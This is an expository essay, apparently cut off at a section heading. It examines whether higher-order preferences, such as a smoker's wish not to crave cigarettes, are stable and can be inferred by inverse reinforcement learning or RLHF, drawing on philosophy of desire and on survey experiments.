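# Higher-order preferences: how stable they are, and whether they can be learned from behaviour

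## How a machine infers preferences from choices

A higher-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a person may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Such preferences matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people value, because some researchers propose that a system should learn and serve them instead of a person's momentary wants. The proposal assumes that higher-order preferences are more stable than momentary wants and more truly the person's own.

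Suppose a woman smokes on 90 evenings out of 100 and says she wishes she did not want to. A machine that orders her groceries has a record of all 100 evenings. It must decide what to conclude about her preferences and whether to put cigarettes on the list.

### Preferences, policies and planners

A preference is a ranking. If smoking stands above not smoking in the smoker's ordering of the two, she prefers smoking. A preference that ranks actions, things or outcomes is first-order. One that ranks her own preferences is higher-order, and the lowest such level is second-order, so her wish not to want cigarettes is a second-order preference. (Philosophers disagree about what such a wish consists in and whether it should overrule the craving.)

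An observer can attribute a preference to her based on what she chose (a revealed preference) or what she said (a stated preference). The 90 evenings reveal a preference for smoking. A guest who asks for tea rather than coffee states a preference for tea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how the idea of revealed preference passed from economics into machine learning. Choices are supposed to show both what a person prefers and how much, on a single numerical scale. Mathematicians and economists have proved that anyone whose rankings obey certain axioms of consistency ranks things as if by such a scale, but this does not show that real people obey the axioms.

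A policy is the rule for what an agent does in each situation; the smoker's policy is to smoke on nine evenings in ten. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving situations and actions numerical scores, for instance 3 for an evening with cigarettes and 1 for an evening without. We can observe her policy in her behaviour, but not her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, connect the two with a planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. One planner always picks the highest-scoring action, another usually picks it but sometimes makes mistakes, and a third picks whatever brings reward soonest and ignores later consequences. In their account, the planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases.

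### From actions back to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, goes the other way, from behaviour to reward:

1. An observer records what the person did and in what situation. Here that is 100 evenings, 90 of them with cigarettes.
2. The observer lists the options she had and what each one leads to. Here there are two options, and one evening is much like another.
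3. The observer assumes a planner.
4. An algorithm searches for a reward function that this planner would have turned into the recorded behaviour. That reward function is the output.

Ng and Russell published the first algorithms of this kind in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally, but a large set of reward functions fits the same optimal behaviour. For example, a function that assigns zero reward to everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the functions that fit, they used a heuristic that favours the one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin.

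The smoker's choices don't fit the model of a perfect planner. Someone who never errs would smoke on all 100 evenings if she preferred smoking and on none if she preferred abstaining. She would smoke on 90 only if she were exactly indifferent, which hardly describes the smoker.

A machine can copy a person's behaviour without inferring a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann list the reasons researchers often prefer to infer one: the system may have to outperform the person, work in situations where nobody has watched her, or be open to inspection. A copy of the smoker's policy would only reproduce her habit of smoking on nine evenings in ten. A reward function that scored both cigarettes and money would also let the machine predict what she does when the price doubles.

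### Noisy rationality

Most work on IRL therefore assumes a planner that makes mistakes. The usual choice is the noisy-rationality rule,

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)),

which makes the probability of an action a proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. For two options only the gap between their rewards counts. Write ΔR for the reward of smoking minus the reward of not smoking, and the rule becomes

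P(smoke) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔR)).

Suppose the gap is 1. With β at 0 she smokes on half her evenings, with β at 1 on 73 per cent of them, and with β at 5 on more than 99 per cent. As β grows without limit, she becomes the perfect planner again. Slips become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. When an action has later consequences, its score includes their expected value, so next year's cough lowers the score of tonight's cigarette.

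Researchers also call the rule Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics, or softmax. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the rule by deriving it for a person who settles for good enough. If an observer knows only that the person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, the rule is the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that assumes as little as possible beyond that fact. A wider margin means a lower β.

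Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the rule also obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options stay the same when a third appears. If the smoker is offered nicotine gum as well, her odds of smoking against taking nothing should remain nine to one. But one would expect the gum to replace a larger share of her smoking than of her abstaining, which would lower those odds.

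### What the machine concludes about the smoker

She smoked on ninety evenings and didn't on ten, so the odds of smoking are 9 to 1. Under the rule, those odds equal exp(βΔR), so βΔR = ln 9, or about 2.2. With β set to 1, smoking scores about 2.2 higher than not smoking. The machine infers that she values smoking and adds cigarettes to the list.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a general form of this calculation called the averaging strategy. The strategy chooses the reward function for which the rule reproduces the frequencies seen so far. The sum of the scores has to be fixed beforehand, because the frequencies determine only the differences between scores. If the smoker's two scores must sum to zero, smoking gets +1.1 and not smoking gets −1.1.

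The gap of 2.2 also depends on β. The record determines only the product of the two, so β = 2 would give a gap of 1.1 and β = 0.5 a gap of 4.4, and another thousand evenings of the same kind would not show which is right. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat β as unknown and start from a probability distribution over its possible values. With a record as simple as the smoker's, any distinction between strong desire and reliable choice would depend entirely on that starting distribution. The sign of the gap, however, is the same for every positive β.

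The machine becomes more certain of that sign as it observes more choices. Jeon and colleagues describe the inference as Bayesian. The machine starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that function, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that smoking beats abstaining by 2.2 and that abstaining beats smoking by 2.2, with β at 1 in both. After one evening of smoking, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. After the full record, they are 9⁸⁰ (a 77-digit number) to 1.

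The calculation cannot use her remark that she wishes she did not want to smoke, because its only two unknowns are a score for smoking and a score for not smoking, and the remark is about her wanting. She may have acted on that wish on the ten smoke-free evenings, but the rule treats them as slips and uses them only to measure how much she likes cigarettes. If she had abstained just once, the gap between the two scores would have been ln 99, or about 4.6.

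So the size of the inferred preference comes entirely from the assumption about errors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a person who is still learning what she likes. The observer can assume only that her average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero over time. An algorithm can then learn which action is best for her, but no algorithm can guarantee good estimates of the sizes of the rewards, however long it observes her.

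The machine can still forecast well. It expects a cigarette on nine evenings in ten and will be right for as long as the habit lasts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a similar example, a daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets her smoking, to show that a model may predict well and still fail to identify what someone values. The weak point is the planner, whose rule allows for random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, and one repeated 90 times looks exactly like a preference. A different planner can reverse the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated diner eats at a doughnut shop on two occasions out of three, but a model that allows for temptation gives a 0.59 probability that he prefers the vegetarian café.

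The difference matters most when the machine acts on what it has inferred. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis want to find policies that serve the observed agent's preferences better than the agent's own behaviour does. If the machine infers that the smoker's evenings without cigarettes are slips, such a policy would make sure she never runs out of cigarettes.

### The same rule in the training of language models

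Developers of language models use the same rule, but apply it to comparisons instead of observed behaviour. As Jeon and colleagues put it, a person giving a demonstration implicitly chooses among everything she could have done, while a person making a comparison chooses between two options she is shown. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep learning. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function so that the probability of preferring one clip depended on the difference between the clips' total rewards, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who wins. This is the two-option formula above with β set to 1, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry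 model, from 1952, and economists call the binary logit. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. The same assumption would raise the smoker's 2.2 to about 2.8.

For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a reward model trained on such comparisons gives each answer a single score, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, class it as a form of IRL. They explain that comparisons are practical because people find it easier to pick the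 better of two answers than to write a good one. RLHF is now only one part of a model's later training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF remains the main way of fitting a model to human preferences.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the Bradley–Terry model as a deliberately minimal approximation and does not claim that human values really are single numbers. That caution applies to the smoker too. If asked to compare an evening with cigarettes to one without, she might well pick the one without, and the same formula would then give abstaining the higher score. The machine would have two reward functions of opposite sign for the same woman, one inferred from how she spends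 her evenings and one from her answers. Even her answers would only rank evenings, and would not express her wish to be without the craving.

### What the wish would have to be

The machine's designers could have it serve the wish and leave cigarettes off the list. But if she voices the wish on Sunday night and has dropped it by Wednesday, or voices it to her doctor but never to her friends, it is no more reliable a guide than the craving. This design therefore depends on whether higher-order preferences are stable over time and across social settings.

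They would also be assuming that the wish is her own. She lives among people who disapprove of smoking, so she may have picked up the wish from them, or she may just be saying what they like to hear. How much of what people want to want comes from their surroundings, and does it matter?

Lastly, the machine would need a way to find out about the wish. She happened to mention it, but many people never will, and a system that learns only from choices can't discover such a wish unless people's behaviour reveals what they would prefer to prefer.

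## What a preference over preferences is, and what authority it has

The smoker says she wishes she did not want to smoke. Since the 1970s, philosophers have studied wishes of this kind mainly to explain free will, and economists mainly to describe a person's conflicts between self-interest and morality. They disagree about what someone with such a wish wants. The smoker may want to be rid of the craving, or she may only want to stop acting on it. A machine that serves her wish must distinguish between these aims, because removing the cigarettes from her cupboard would stop her smoking without ending the craving.

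### Frankfurt's three addicts

Most of the discussion stems from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982). Frankfurt writes about desires where economists write about preferences. A desire is a pull towards something, and a person can have two that conflict. Desires have orders, as preferences do, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire.

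Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving felt like. He wants to want the drug, and feeling the craving would be enough to satisfy him. He has no wish to take the drug and may even arrange things so that he can't.

Other second-order desires are about which desire a person acts on, as when a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone to act that person's will, and he calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. Such a volition implies that the person already has the first-order desire, whereas the physician has no desire for the drug yet.

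The smoker's remark could express either. If she has a second-order volition, she wants to act on her desire to abstain this evening. She must then have such a desire, and it may explain her ten evenings without cigarettes. Or she may wish the craving would go away, as she might wish an itch would, and be content to smoke while it lasts.

Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He counts all non-human animals, very young children and perhaps some adults as wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person.

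He illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it:

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants his desire to abstain to be his will, and it never is.
- The wanton addict may feel the same two conflicting desires, but has no stake in which of them prevails.
- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

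A record of their drug-taking would not distinguish the unwilling addict from the willing one. Yet the unwilling addict can say that the force moving him is not his own, because in forming his second-order volition he has identified himself with the desire to abstain and withdrawn from the desire to take the drug. The willing addict's will is not free either, since his craving would make him take the drug whichever desire he wanted to act on. But Frankfurt argues that he takes it of his own free will and may be morally responsible for doing so.

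Second-order volitions are not necessarily wise. Frankfurt notes that a person may form them capriciously and that they need not express a moral view.

### Sen's ranking of rankings and Jeffrey's single ranking

The economist Amartya Sen arrived at a similar structure in *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974) and *Rational Fools* (1977). Standard economic theory gives each person one ranking and uses it to describe what she chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks ought to happen. Sen objected that one ranking cannot describe all three, and proposed that people also rank rankings. The smoker acts on a ranking with smoking at the top, but she places the opposite ranking above it.

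Sen's main illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each ranks the outcomes in this order: defecting while the other cooperates, both cooperating, both defecting, and cooperating while the other defects. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get their third choice. If each instead ranked joint cooperation first, each would cooperate if sure that the other would, and both would do better even by their original rankings. So someone with the original ranking has a reason to wish that everyone, herself included, had the other one, or at least acted as if they did. Sen concluded that a morality can take the form of a ranking of possible preferences. His framework can describe such wishes, but it doesn't settle how much they should count against the preferences people actually have.

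In *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey uses a single ranking for both first-order and higher-order preferences. In his decision theory people rank propositions, and "she prefers smoking to abstaining" is a proposition, just as "she smokes tonight" is. A smoker can prefer smoking and also prefer to prefer abstaining without contradicting herself, because the first preference compares two ways of spending an evening and the second compares two states of her own mind.

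### Ji's axioms

Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, axiomatizes the idea. The paper opens with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. Her husband asks why she didn't just tell him to do them, and she answers that he should want to. She cares about both the dishes and what his choice reveals, and Ji's model identifies these two concerns separately. The evaluator and the chooser can also be the same person.

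An earlier version, Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, sets outcomes aside and looks only at the value of choosing. An act of choosing consists of an option and the menu it came from. Eight axioms restrict how the evaluator ranks such acts:

- Only the chosen option matters. The evaluator ignores how the chooser would order the rejected ones, and neither likes nor dislikes indifference as such (two axioms).
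- The ranking covers every pair of choices and contains no cycles. Mixing two choices with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse their order, and there are no sudden jumps (three axioms).
- The evaluator has an ideal ranking of the options and applies it to every menu (two axioms).
- Given any two menus, there is a choice from one that the evaluator values exactly as much as some choice from the other (one axiom, which Ji calls Relativity).

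The most important axiom is Relativity. Suppose an investor compares two business owners, one who took $10 when the alternative was nothing and one who took $20 when he could have had $30. Although the second has more money, the first has shown that he prefers more money to less. The axiom also implies that all forced choices have equal value, since someone with only one option gives nothing up.

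Ji proves that a ranking satisfies the eight axioms exactly when a formula of this kind represents it:

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here x is the chosen option, A is the menu, v is a score on the ideal ranking, and r(A) is the option on the menu that the evaluator judges the choice against. This reference may be the best option, the worst or something in between. If it is the best, a choice can bring guilt but never pride, which Ji calls pure paternalism. If it is the worst, a choice can bring pride but never guilt, which is pure libertarianism.

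Suppose the smoker judges her own choices and scores abstaining at 1 and smoking at 0. The formula then gives these values:

| Reference option | She freely abstains | She freely smokes | She smokes on 9 evenings in 10 | There are no cigarettes to be had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | 0 | −1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| A coin toss between the two | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Smoking | +1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |

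With either of the first two references, a woman with her record would be better off if the machine left cigarettes off the list. With the third, she would rather keep the option, because she values occasionally refusing a cigarette and would get no such value from an empty cupboard. (The table counts only the value of choosing, not her health or her enjoyment of smoking.) All three women have the same ideal, so the machine could not work out what to order from that ideal alone.

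The model covers less than her remark does. Ji uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it, and distinguishes this from caring about someone's desires. A wife may still be upset when her husband willingly does the dishes, because she knows he dislikes doing them. Likewise, a smoker who abstains with difficulty has made the choice she wanted to make, but she still has the craving.

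### Four things that are not higher-order preferences

People most often confuse second-order preferences with long-term goals. A man who gets up at six to train for a spring marathon has a first-order preference about a distant outcome, and he may have no view on whether he should enjoy getting up. A wedding guest who wishes she felt like dancing has a second-order preference, though it may last only for the evening. The smoker could want to be healthy at seventy and still be fond of her craving.

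A second-order preference can also differ from a judgement of what is good. Ji retells a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about a young man, Bruce, who agrees to take part in a crime but loses his nerve and leaves before it begins. Leaving is right by Bruce's own sense of morality. He might still wish that he had not given in to his fear, and that wish would be a second-order preference for the course he judges to be worse.

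People also have preferences about how their preferences are formed, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues discuss in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). A woman might discover that covert advertising gave her a taste for a certain perfume, and be glad to have the taste but object to how she got it. The smoker, by contrast, might have knowingly taken up smoking at nineteen and have no complaint about that, but want the craving gone.

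Finally, economists use the phrase "higher-order risk preferences" for something unrelated. The orders correspond to successive derivatives of a utility function, and the preferences concern only risk. For example, a person will receive either $100 or $60 on a coin toss, and must add a fair gamble of plus or minus $20 to one of the two results. Economists call her prudent, the third-order trait, if she adds it to the $100. She may be content with being prudent, or she may wish she worried less about money. Only that wish would be a higher-order preference as philosophers use the term.

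### The argument for letting the higher preference win

The proposal to serve higher-order preferences in place of momentary wants rests on an argument that can be set out as follows:

1. A person can have a preference about which of her preferences governs her actions, and it can oppose the one that actually does.
2. In forming it she takes sides, and the preference she sides with is more truly her own.
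3. Anyone who acts on her behalf should serve what is more truly her own.
4. So when the two conflict, they should follow the higher-order preference.

The example of the unwilling addict makes the first premise hard to deny. The second premise is close to what Frankfurt says about identification. The third goes beyond his account, since he wanted to explain freedom and responsibility and didn't say what to do for an unwilling addict.

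### Why stop at the second order?

Watson disputes the second premise, arguing that higher-order desires are just more desires. If someone can be indifferent to which of her first-order desires wins, she can be equally indifferent to her second-order ones, making her a wanton at the second level. Her second-order desire has authority only if she identifies with it. But if identifying with a desire means having a desire of the next order in its favour, she needs a third-order desire to back the second, a fourth to back the third, and so on.

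Frankfurt had already accepted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and that a person who kept forming desires of ever higher orders would never identify with anything. He answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders at once. If a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate, he can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise.

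In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters quotes the objection that a "decisive commitment" of this sort merely forbids any further ascent to higher-order desires. One might add that people cannot close a question just by deciding it is closed if there are still grounds for asking it. Frankfurt later developed the notions of identification and satisfaction. Satisfaction is roughly the absence of any urge to change how one's desires are arranged. Peeters grants that both notions stop the regress but denies that they explain what makes someone a person.

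*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates structural accounts of autonomy, such as those of Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, from procedural ones, such as those of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Mele, and treats them as two responses to the regress. Broadly, structural accounts explain autonomy by how a person's attitudes fit together now, and procedural accounts by how she arrived at them. The paper argues that neither kind accounts well for how people actually attribute autonomy to one another.

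Frankfurt's reply does seem to stop the regress for someone who is wholehearted. But then the authority comes from her commitment, and the fact that the commitment is higher-order adds nothing. Watson reaches a similar conclusion in *Free Agency* (1975), where he locates authority in a person's values, the principles and ends that she would pick out, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. A losing squash player who longs to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet sees no value in doing so, and he doesn't need a second-order desire to make that judgement.

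Values are hard to identify too. Watson observes that a desire can affect someone's judgement while it lasts, so a smoker might sincerely call a cigarette after dinner one of the good things in life and disagree the next morning. He also thinks that an aversion to divorce may come from upbringing alone and only seem like a value. He admits that his own account has the same gap as Frankfurt's. The citizens of *Brave New World* might want exactly what they want to want because someone has conditioned them to.

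### Judgements of the true self

The second premise remains intuitively appealing despite these difficulties. Most people who hear about the unwilling addict feel that his real self wants to stop. Knobe (2024) argues in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* that this feeling has nothing to do with what the addict wants to want.

In the first of Knobe's cases, Sandra craves heroin but wishes she did not, and many people think the craving is not part of her true self. In the reverse case, she has a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in with her friends, who use it. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, yet people tend to count it as part of her true self. Knobe's explanation is that people assume a person's true self draws her towards what they themselves think is good.

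Knobe's last case is meant to exclude judgments of good and bad. A student is torn between two majors, A and B. She stays up at night reading about A, but on reflection she always concludes that she ought to study B, and she wants to stop wanting A. Knobe reports that most people take the desire for A, which she rejects, to be the truer one, but he gives no figures for this case.

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) tested whether judgments about a person's true self depend on whether the person's desire is seen as good or bad. They gave 54 undergraduates a story about a man called Jim. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels pulled towards discrimination, and wishes the pull would stop. In the other, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels pulled towards equality, and wishes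 that pull would stop. The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), and agreed more with both when the pull was towards equality. The statement that Jim's true self drew him in the direction of the pull had an average rating of 4.07 when the pull was towards equality and 5.63 when it was towards discrimination. The averages for the statement that he actually valued what he was pulled towards were 4.41 and 6.63.

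Jim rejects the pull in both versions, so his second-order preference cannot explain the difference. The experiment therefore shows that something else matters. But because neither version removes the preference, the experiment can't show that the preference is irrelevant.

In another of the five experiments, Newman and colleagues had 327 adults read about good or bad acts done either deliberately or on an overwhelming impulse. In one story, a man gives his only jacket to a homeless man in freezing weather. Participants separately rated, from 1 to 9, how far the act reflected the man's true self and how far he had wanted to have the impulse. For good acts, the rating for wanting the impulse was 6.76 when the act was deliberate and 5.53 when it was impulsive, while the true-self rating was almost the same (7.18 and 7.14). For bad acts, both ratings were lower when the act was impulsive: 4.81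 against 6.18 for wanting the impulse, and 6.11 against 7.11 for the true self. True-self ratings helped to explain how participants assigned praise and blame, but ratings of wanting the impulse did not. The pattern of praise and blame was itself weak in this sample (p = 0.08).

To test for cause and effect, Newman and colleagues told some of 570 adults that a man called John was good deep down, and told the rest that he was evil deep down. Participants then read one of the earlier stories. Those who believed that John was evil were more willing overall to say that he valued discrimination, was happy in a bad life, or deserved blame. The effect was a moderate 0.53 standard deviations for happiness but only 0.10 for valuing, the measure closest to Frankfurt's subject.

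The judgements also depend on who is judging. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which one man reflectively accepts homosexuality but feels distaste for it, and another reflectively condemns it but desires men. Liberal participants tended to count the accepting belief, but not the condemning one, as part of the true self, and conservatives did the reverse. Early research used only American adults, but *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports that misanthropes, and people in three cultures where people define themselves more by their ties to others, also believe the true self is good.

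These experiments all record what onlookers think of somebody else. Onlookers may be wrong about what is truly a person's own, so a majority verdict would not refute Frankfurt. The results do show that addiction is a poor example to argue from. A reader who thinks smoking is bad will side with the smoker's wish whether or not higher-order preferences have any authority. A fairer test is a non-smoker who wishes she liked cigarettes because all her friends smoke. A rule that always follows the higher-order preference would have the machine add cigarettes to her list.

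### Strong wants and weak wishes

The third premise is doubtful even when a wish is plainly the person's own. A man who can go to one concert tonight might prefer jazz to opera but wish he preferred opera. His wish gives him a reason to take a course on Verdi, or to sit through a few operas in the hope of acquiring the taste, but it does not make tonight's opera any better for him as he now is. On this view, second-order preferences are relevant to actions that change or maintain first-order preferences, but not to actions with ordinary ends, such as a pleasant evening.

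For the smoker, the view supports nicotine patches and counselling. It supports leaving cigarettes off the list only to the extent that going without them would weaken the craving.

A defender of the higher preference could reply that the smoker has a second-order volition, so she does want to abstain tonight. But by Frankfurt's reasoning, she then also has a first-order desire to abstain, which the machine can weigh directly against the craving. It isn't clear why the volition should add further weight. If she wants to abstain for the sake of her lungs, and wants that desire to win for the same reason, she has only one reason to abstain.

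Jeffrey's single ranking makes it easier to see what she would gain or lose. It can include combinations of what she does and what she craves, for example, from best to worst:

1. She has no craving and does not smoke.
2. She has the craving and smokes.
3. She has the craving and does not smoke.

If this is her ranking, a machine that leaves cigarettes off the list moves her from the second state to the third, which she likes less. Helping her lose the craving would move her to the first. Another woman might rank the third state above the second but smoke against that ranking on 90 evenings out of 100. She would be grateful if the machine left cigarettes off the list. Both women can truthfully say they wish they did not want to smoke.

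A preference's authority depends on its strength as well as its order. A cellist might love her instrument more than anything else and, when the rent is due, faintly wish that she loved accountancy instead. If higher-order preferences always took priority, anyone acting for her should steer her towards accountancy. Few people would accept that. Giving priority only to higher-order preferences that are strong and considered would avoid this result, but their authority would then come from strength and reflection, which a first-order preference can also have.

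A machine would therefore have to compare how strong the two preferences are. Suppose the smoker scores an evening without the craving at 10, one with the craving and a cigarette at 9.5, and one with the craving but no cigarette at 3. Being rid of the craving is worth 0.5 to her and a cigarette is worth 6.5, so a treatment whose discomfort takes 1 point off each evening isn't worth having. If the scores are 10, 3 and 2, the order is the same, but being rid of the craving is worth 7, so the treatment is well worth having.

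## How stable higher-order preferences are when measured

A machine that weighs the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving against the craving itself has to use figures that may go out of date. If she values being rid of the craving at 7 in March and 0.5 in April, she may no longer want the treatment by the time it starts.

### Four kinds of stability

A preference can be stable in one respect and unstable in another.

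- It is stable over time if the person gives the same answer to the same question, in the same setting, at a later date. Every Sunday a boy tells his grandmother that he wishes he enjoyed the piano, and every Monday he tells his friends that he has no such wish. Each answer is stable over time, but they don't agree across contexts.
- It is stable across contexts if the answer does not depend on who is present or who will hear of it. After seeing a film about slaughterhouses, a woman tells her family, her butcher and her vegan colleague that she wishes she had no taste for meat. By the summer she tells all three that she has dropped the wish.
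- It is stable across wordings if different phrasings of a question get the same answer. However his friends put it to him, a clerk says he wishes he were hungrier for promotion. Then one of them asks why. He realises he had supposed that ambitious people are happier, which isn't true of the ones he knows, and he gives up the wish.
- It is stable under reflection if it survives more thought and better information. A nurse has wondered for years whether to care more about politics and always concludes that she wishes she did. But she rejects the statement that she ought to care more, because "ought" sounds to her like a reproach. A questionnaire with only that statement on it would miss her wish.

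Endorsement is approval on reflection, so the clerk's wish never had much of it, however often he repeated it.

### Change and noise

Even someone whose preference never changes will sometimes answer differently when asked again. If she gives the answer that matches her preference nine times in ten, two of her answers will agree when both match it or both don't, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The other 18 per cent of pairs of answers would differ.

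If one person in ten really changes her mind within a year, agreement after a year falls to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 0.76, and 24 per cent of answers differ. A researcher who saw only the 24 per cent could not tell how much of it was real change. To find out, the researcher can also repeat the question on the same day, because slips occur at both intervals but real change mostly takes longer than a day.

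Two interviews a year apart also can't show what kind of change occurred. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes a person who alternates between several preferences, as she moves between roles or goals, from a person whose single preference evolves with experience. A third interview would help tell them apart, because someone who alternates will often return to her first answer.

### Siding with self-control or with spontaneity

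Liu (2025) lists a manuscript, in preparation with three colleagues, on the origins and implications of second-order preferences. In their account, a first-order preference is what a person is inclined to do without deliberating, and a second-order preference is what she arrives at by reflecting on her values and beliefs. The inclination need not be bodily. For example, a man who once decided that hard work matters may now work every weekend out of habit while wishing he didn't want to. If this is right, a second-order preference should last about as long as the values and beliefs behind it, though this is a prediction rather than a measured result. *Through the looking glass of choice*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, studies such conflicts, how people infer one another's preferences, and how they behave when others may judge them.

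Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues (2021), in *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, came closer to measuring higher-order preferences themselves. Their title refers to a rhetorical question in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*: how many people vow to smoke more cigarettes next year? Grubiak and colleagues wanted to know whether people do side with their long-term goals, and whether they would still do so just after being reminded of pleasure.

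The researchers recruited 240 UK residents online, with a median age of 31. Half first recalled a meal they had particularly enjoyed, and half recalled an effort that had been good for their health and left them satisfied. Everyone then read the same 32 statements in random order and rated from 1 to 7 how well they recognised themselves in each. Sixteen statements favoured self-control, and the rest favoured spontaneity, or being free to respond to situations as they arise. The researchers reversed the scores for the spontaneity statements so that a high number always meant support for self-control.

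| Type of statement | Example | Average after recalling a meal | Average after recalling a healthy effort | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes for more self-control | Wishing to take more exercise | 4.22 | 4.36 | 0.21 |
| Wishes for more spontaneity | Wishing to care less about being in good shape | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.31 |
| Regrets | Often regretting a restaurant dessert | 3.80 | 3.95 | 0.08 |
| Importance in life | Thinking it important to resist temptation | 3.77 | 3.76 | 0.89 |
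| All 32 statements | | 4.06 | 4.08 | 0.76 |

The recall task made almost no difference. Participants also leaned only slightly towards self-control, averaging 4.17 across the 24 statements about everyday wishes and regrets, where the midpoint was 4.

This is limited evidence that such judgements are steady. Recalling a meal changes what a person is thinking about but not who is in the room or who will find out, so the survey did not test stability across social contexts. It also took place in a single session, so it could not test stability over time.

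Each participant did only one of the two recall tasks, so an unchanged average could hide people moving in opposite directions. There is weak evidence that some did. On the statements about importance in life, men who had recalled a healthy effort scored higher than men who had recalled a meal (4.00 against 3.61), while women who had recalled a healthy effort scored lower than the other women (3.63 against 3.87). Both differences are statistically significant, but Grubiak and colleagues had not planned to compare men with women, and they caution against giving the result much weight.

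Many of the statements are also not about second-order preferences. For example, the wish to eat more fruit is about diet, not tastes. The clearest second-order statements are the wish to care less about being in good shape and the wish to feel less bad about lazing around, which averaged 3.6 and 4.3 on the original 1-to-7 scale, before any reversal. These wishes are also the opposite of the smoker's, because the people who hold them want their prudent motives to be weaker.

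### General principles and particular wishes

The researchers had hoped to combine all 32 statements into one scale, but only the 24 everyday statements, such as those about regretting desserts, formed a reliable one. The other 8, about importance in life, included belief in resisting temptation and had almost no correlation with that scale (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). These 8 also correlated weakly with each other, which would weaken any correlation with the scale, but the standard correction for this raises the figure only to about 0.11.

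Responses to the general statements were also mixed. Participants tended to agree that it is important to make long-term plans and stick to them, averaging 4.9 out of 7. They agreed more strongly, at 5.9, that occasional treats are an important source of happiness for them even if the treats are bad for their health. An interviewer who used only one of these statements would get a very different impression of the participants depending on which one they chose.

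Asking people about a general principle is different from asking them about a particular regret. The survey shows that a machine can't infer the answer to the second question from the answer to the first, but it doesn't show that people contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question.

Another problem with wording would affect any attempt to retest the smoker. Whether people wish for more of something depends partly on how much they already have. Participants with healthier diets scored lower on wishes for more self-control, though they scored higher on the importance of self-control in life. Grubiak and colleagues suggest that people with healthy habits may approve of self-control but not want more of it than they have. Similarly, if the smoker has lost her craving a year later, she will no longer say she wishes she did not want to smoke, because her wish has come true. It would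 be better to ask her both times whether she would rather have the craving or be without it.

### Conflicts in the course of a day

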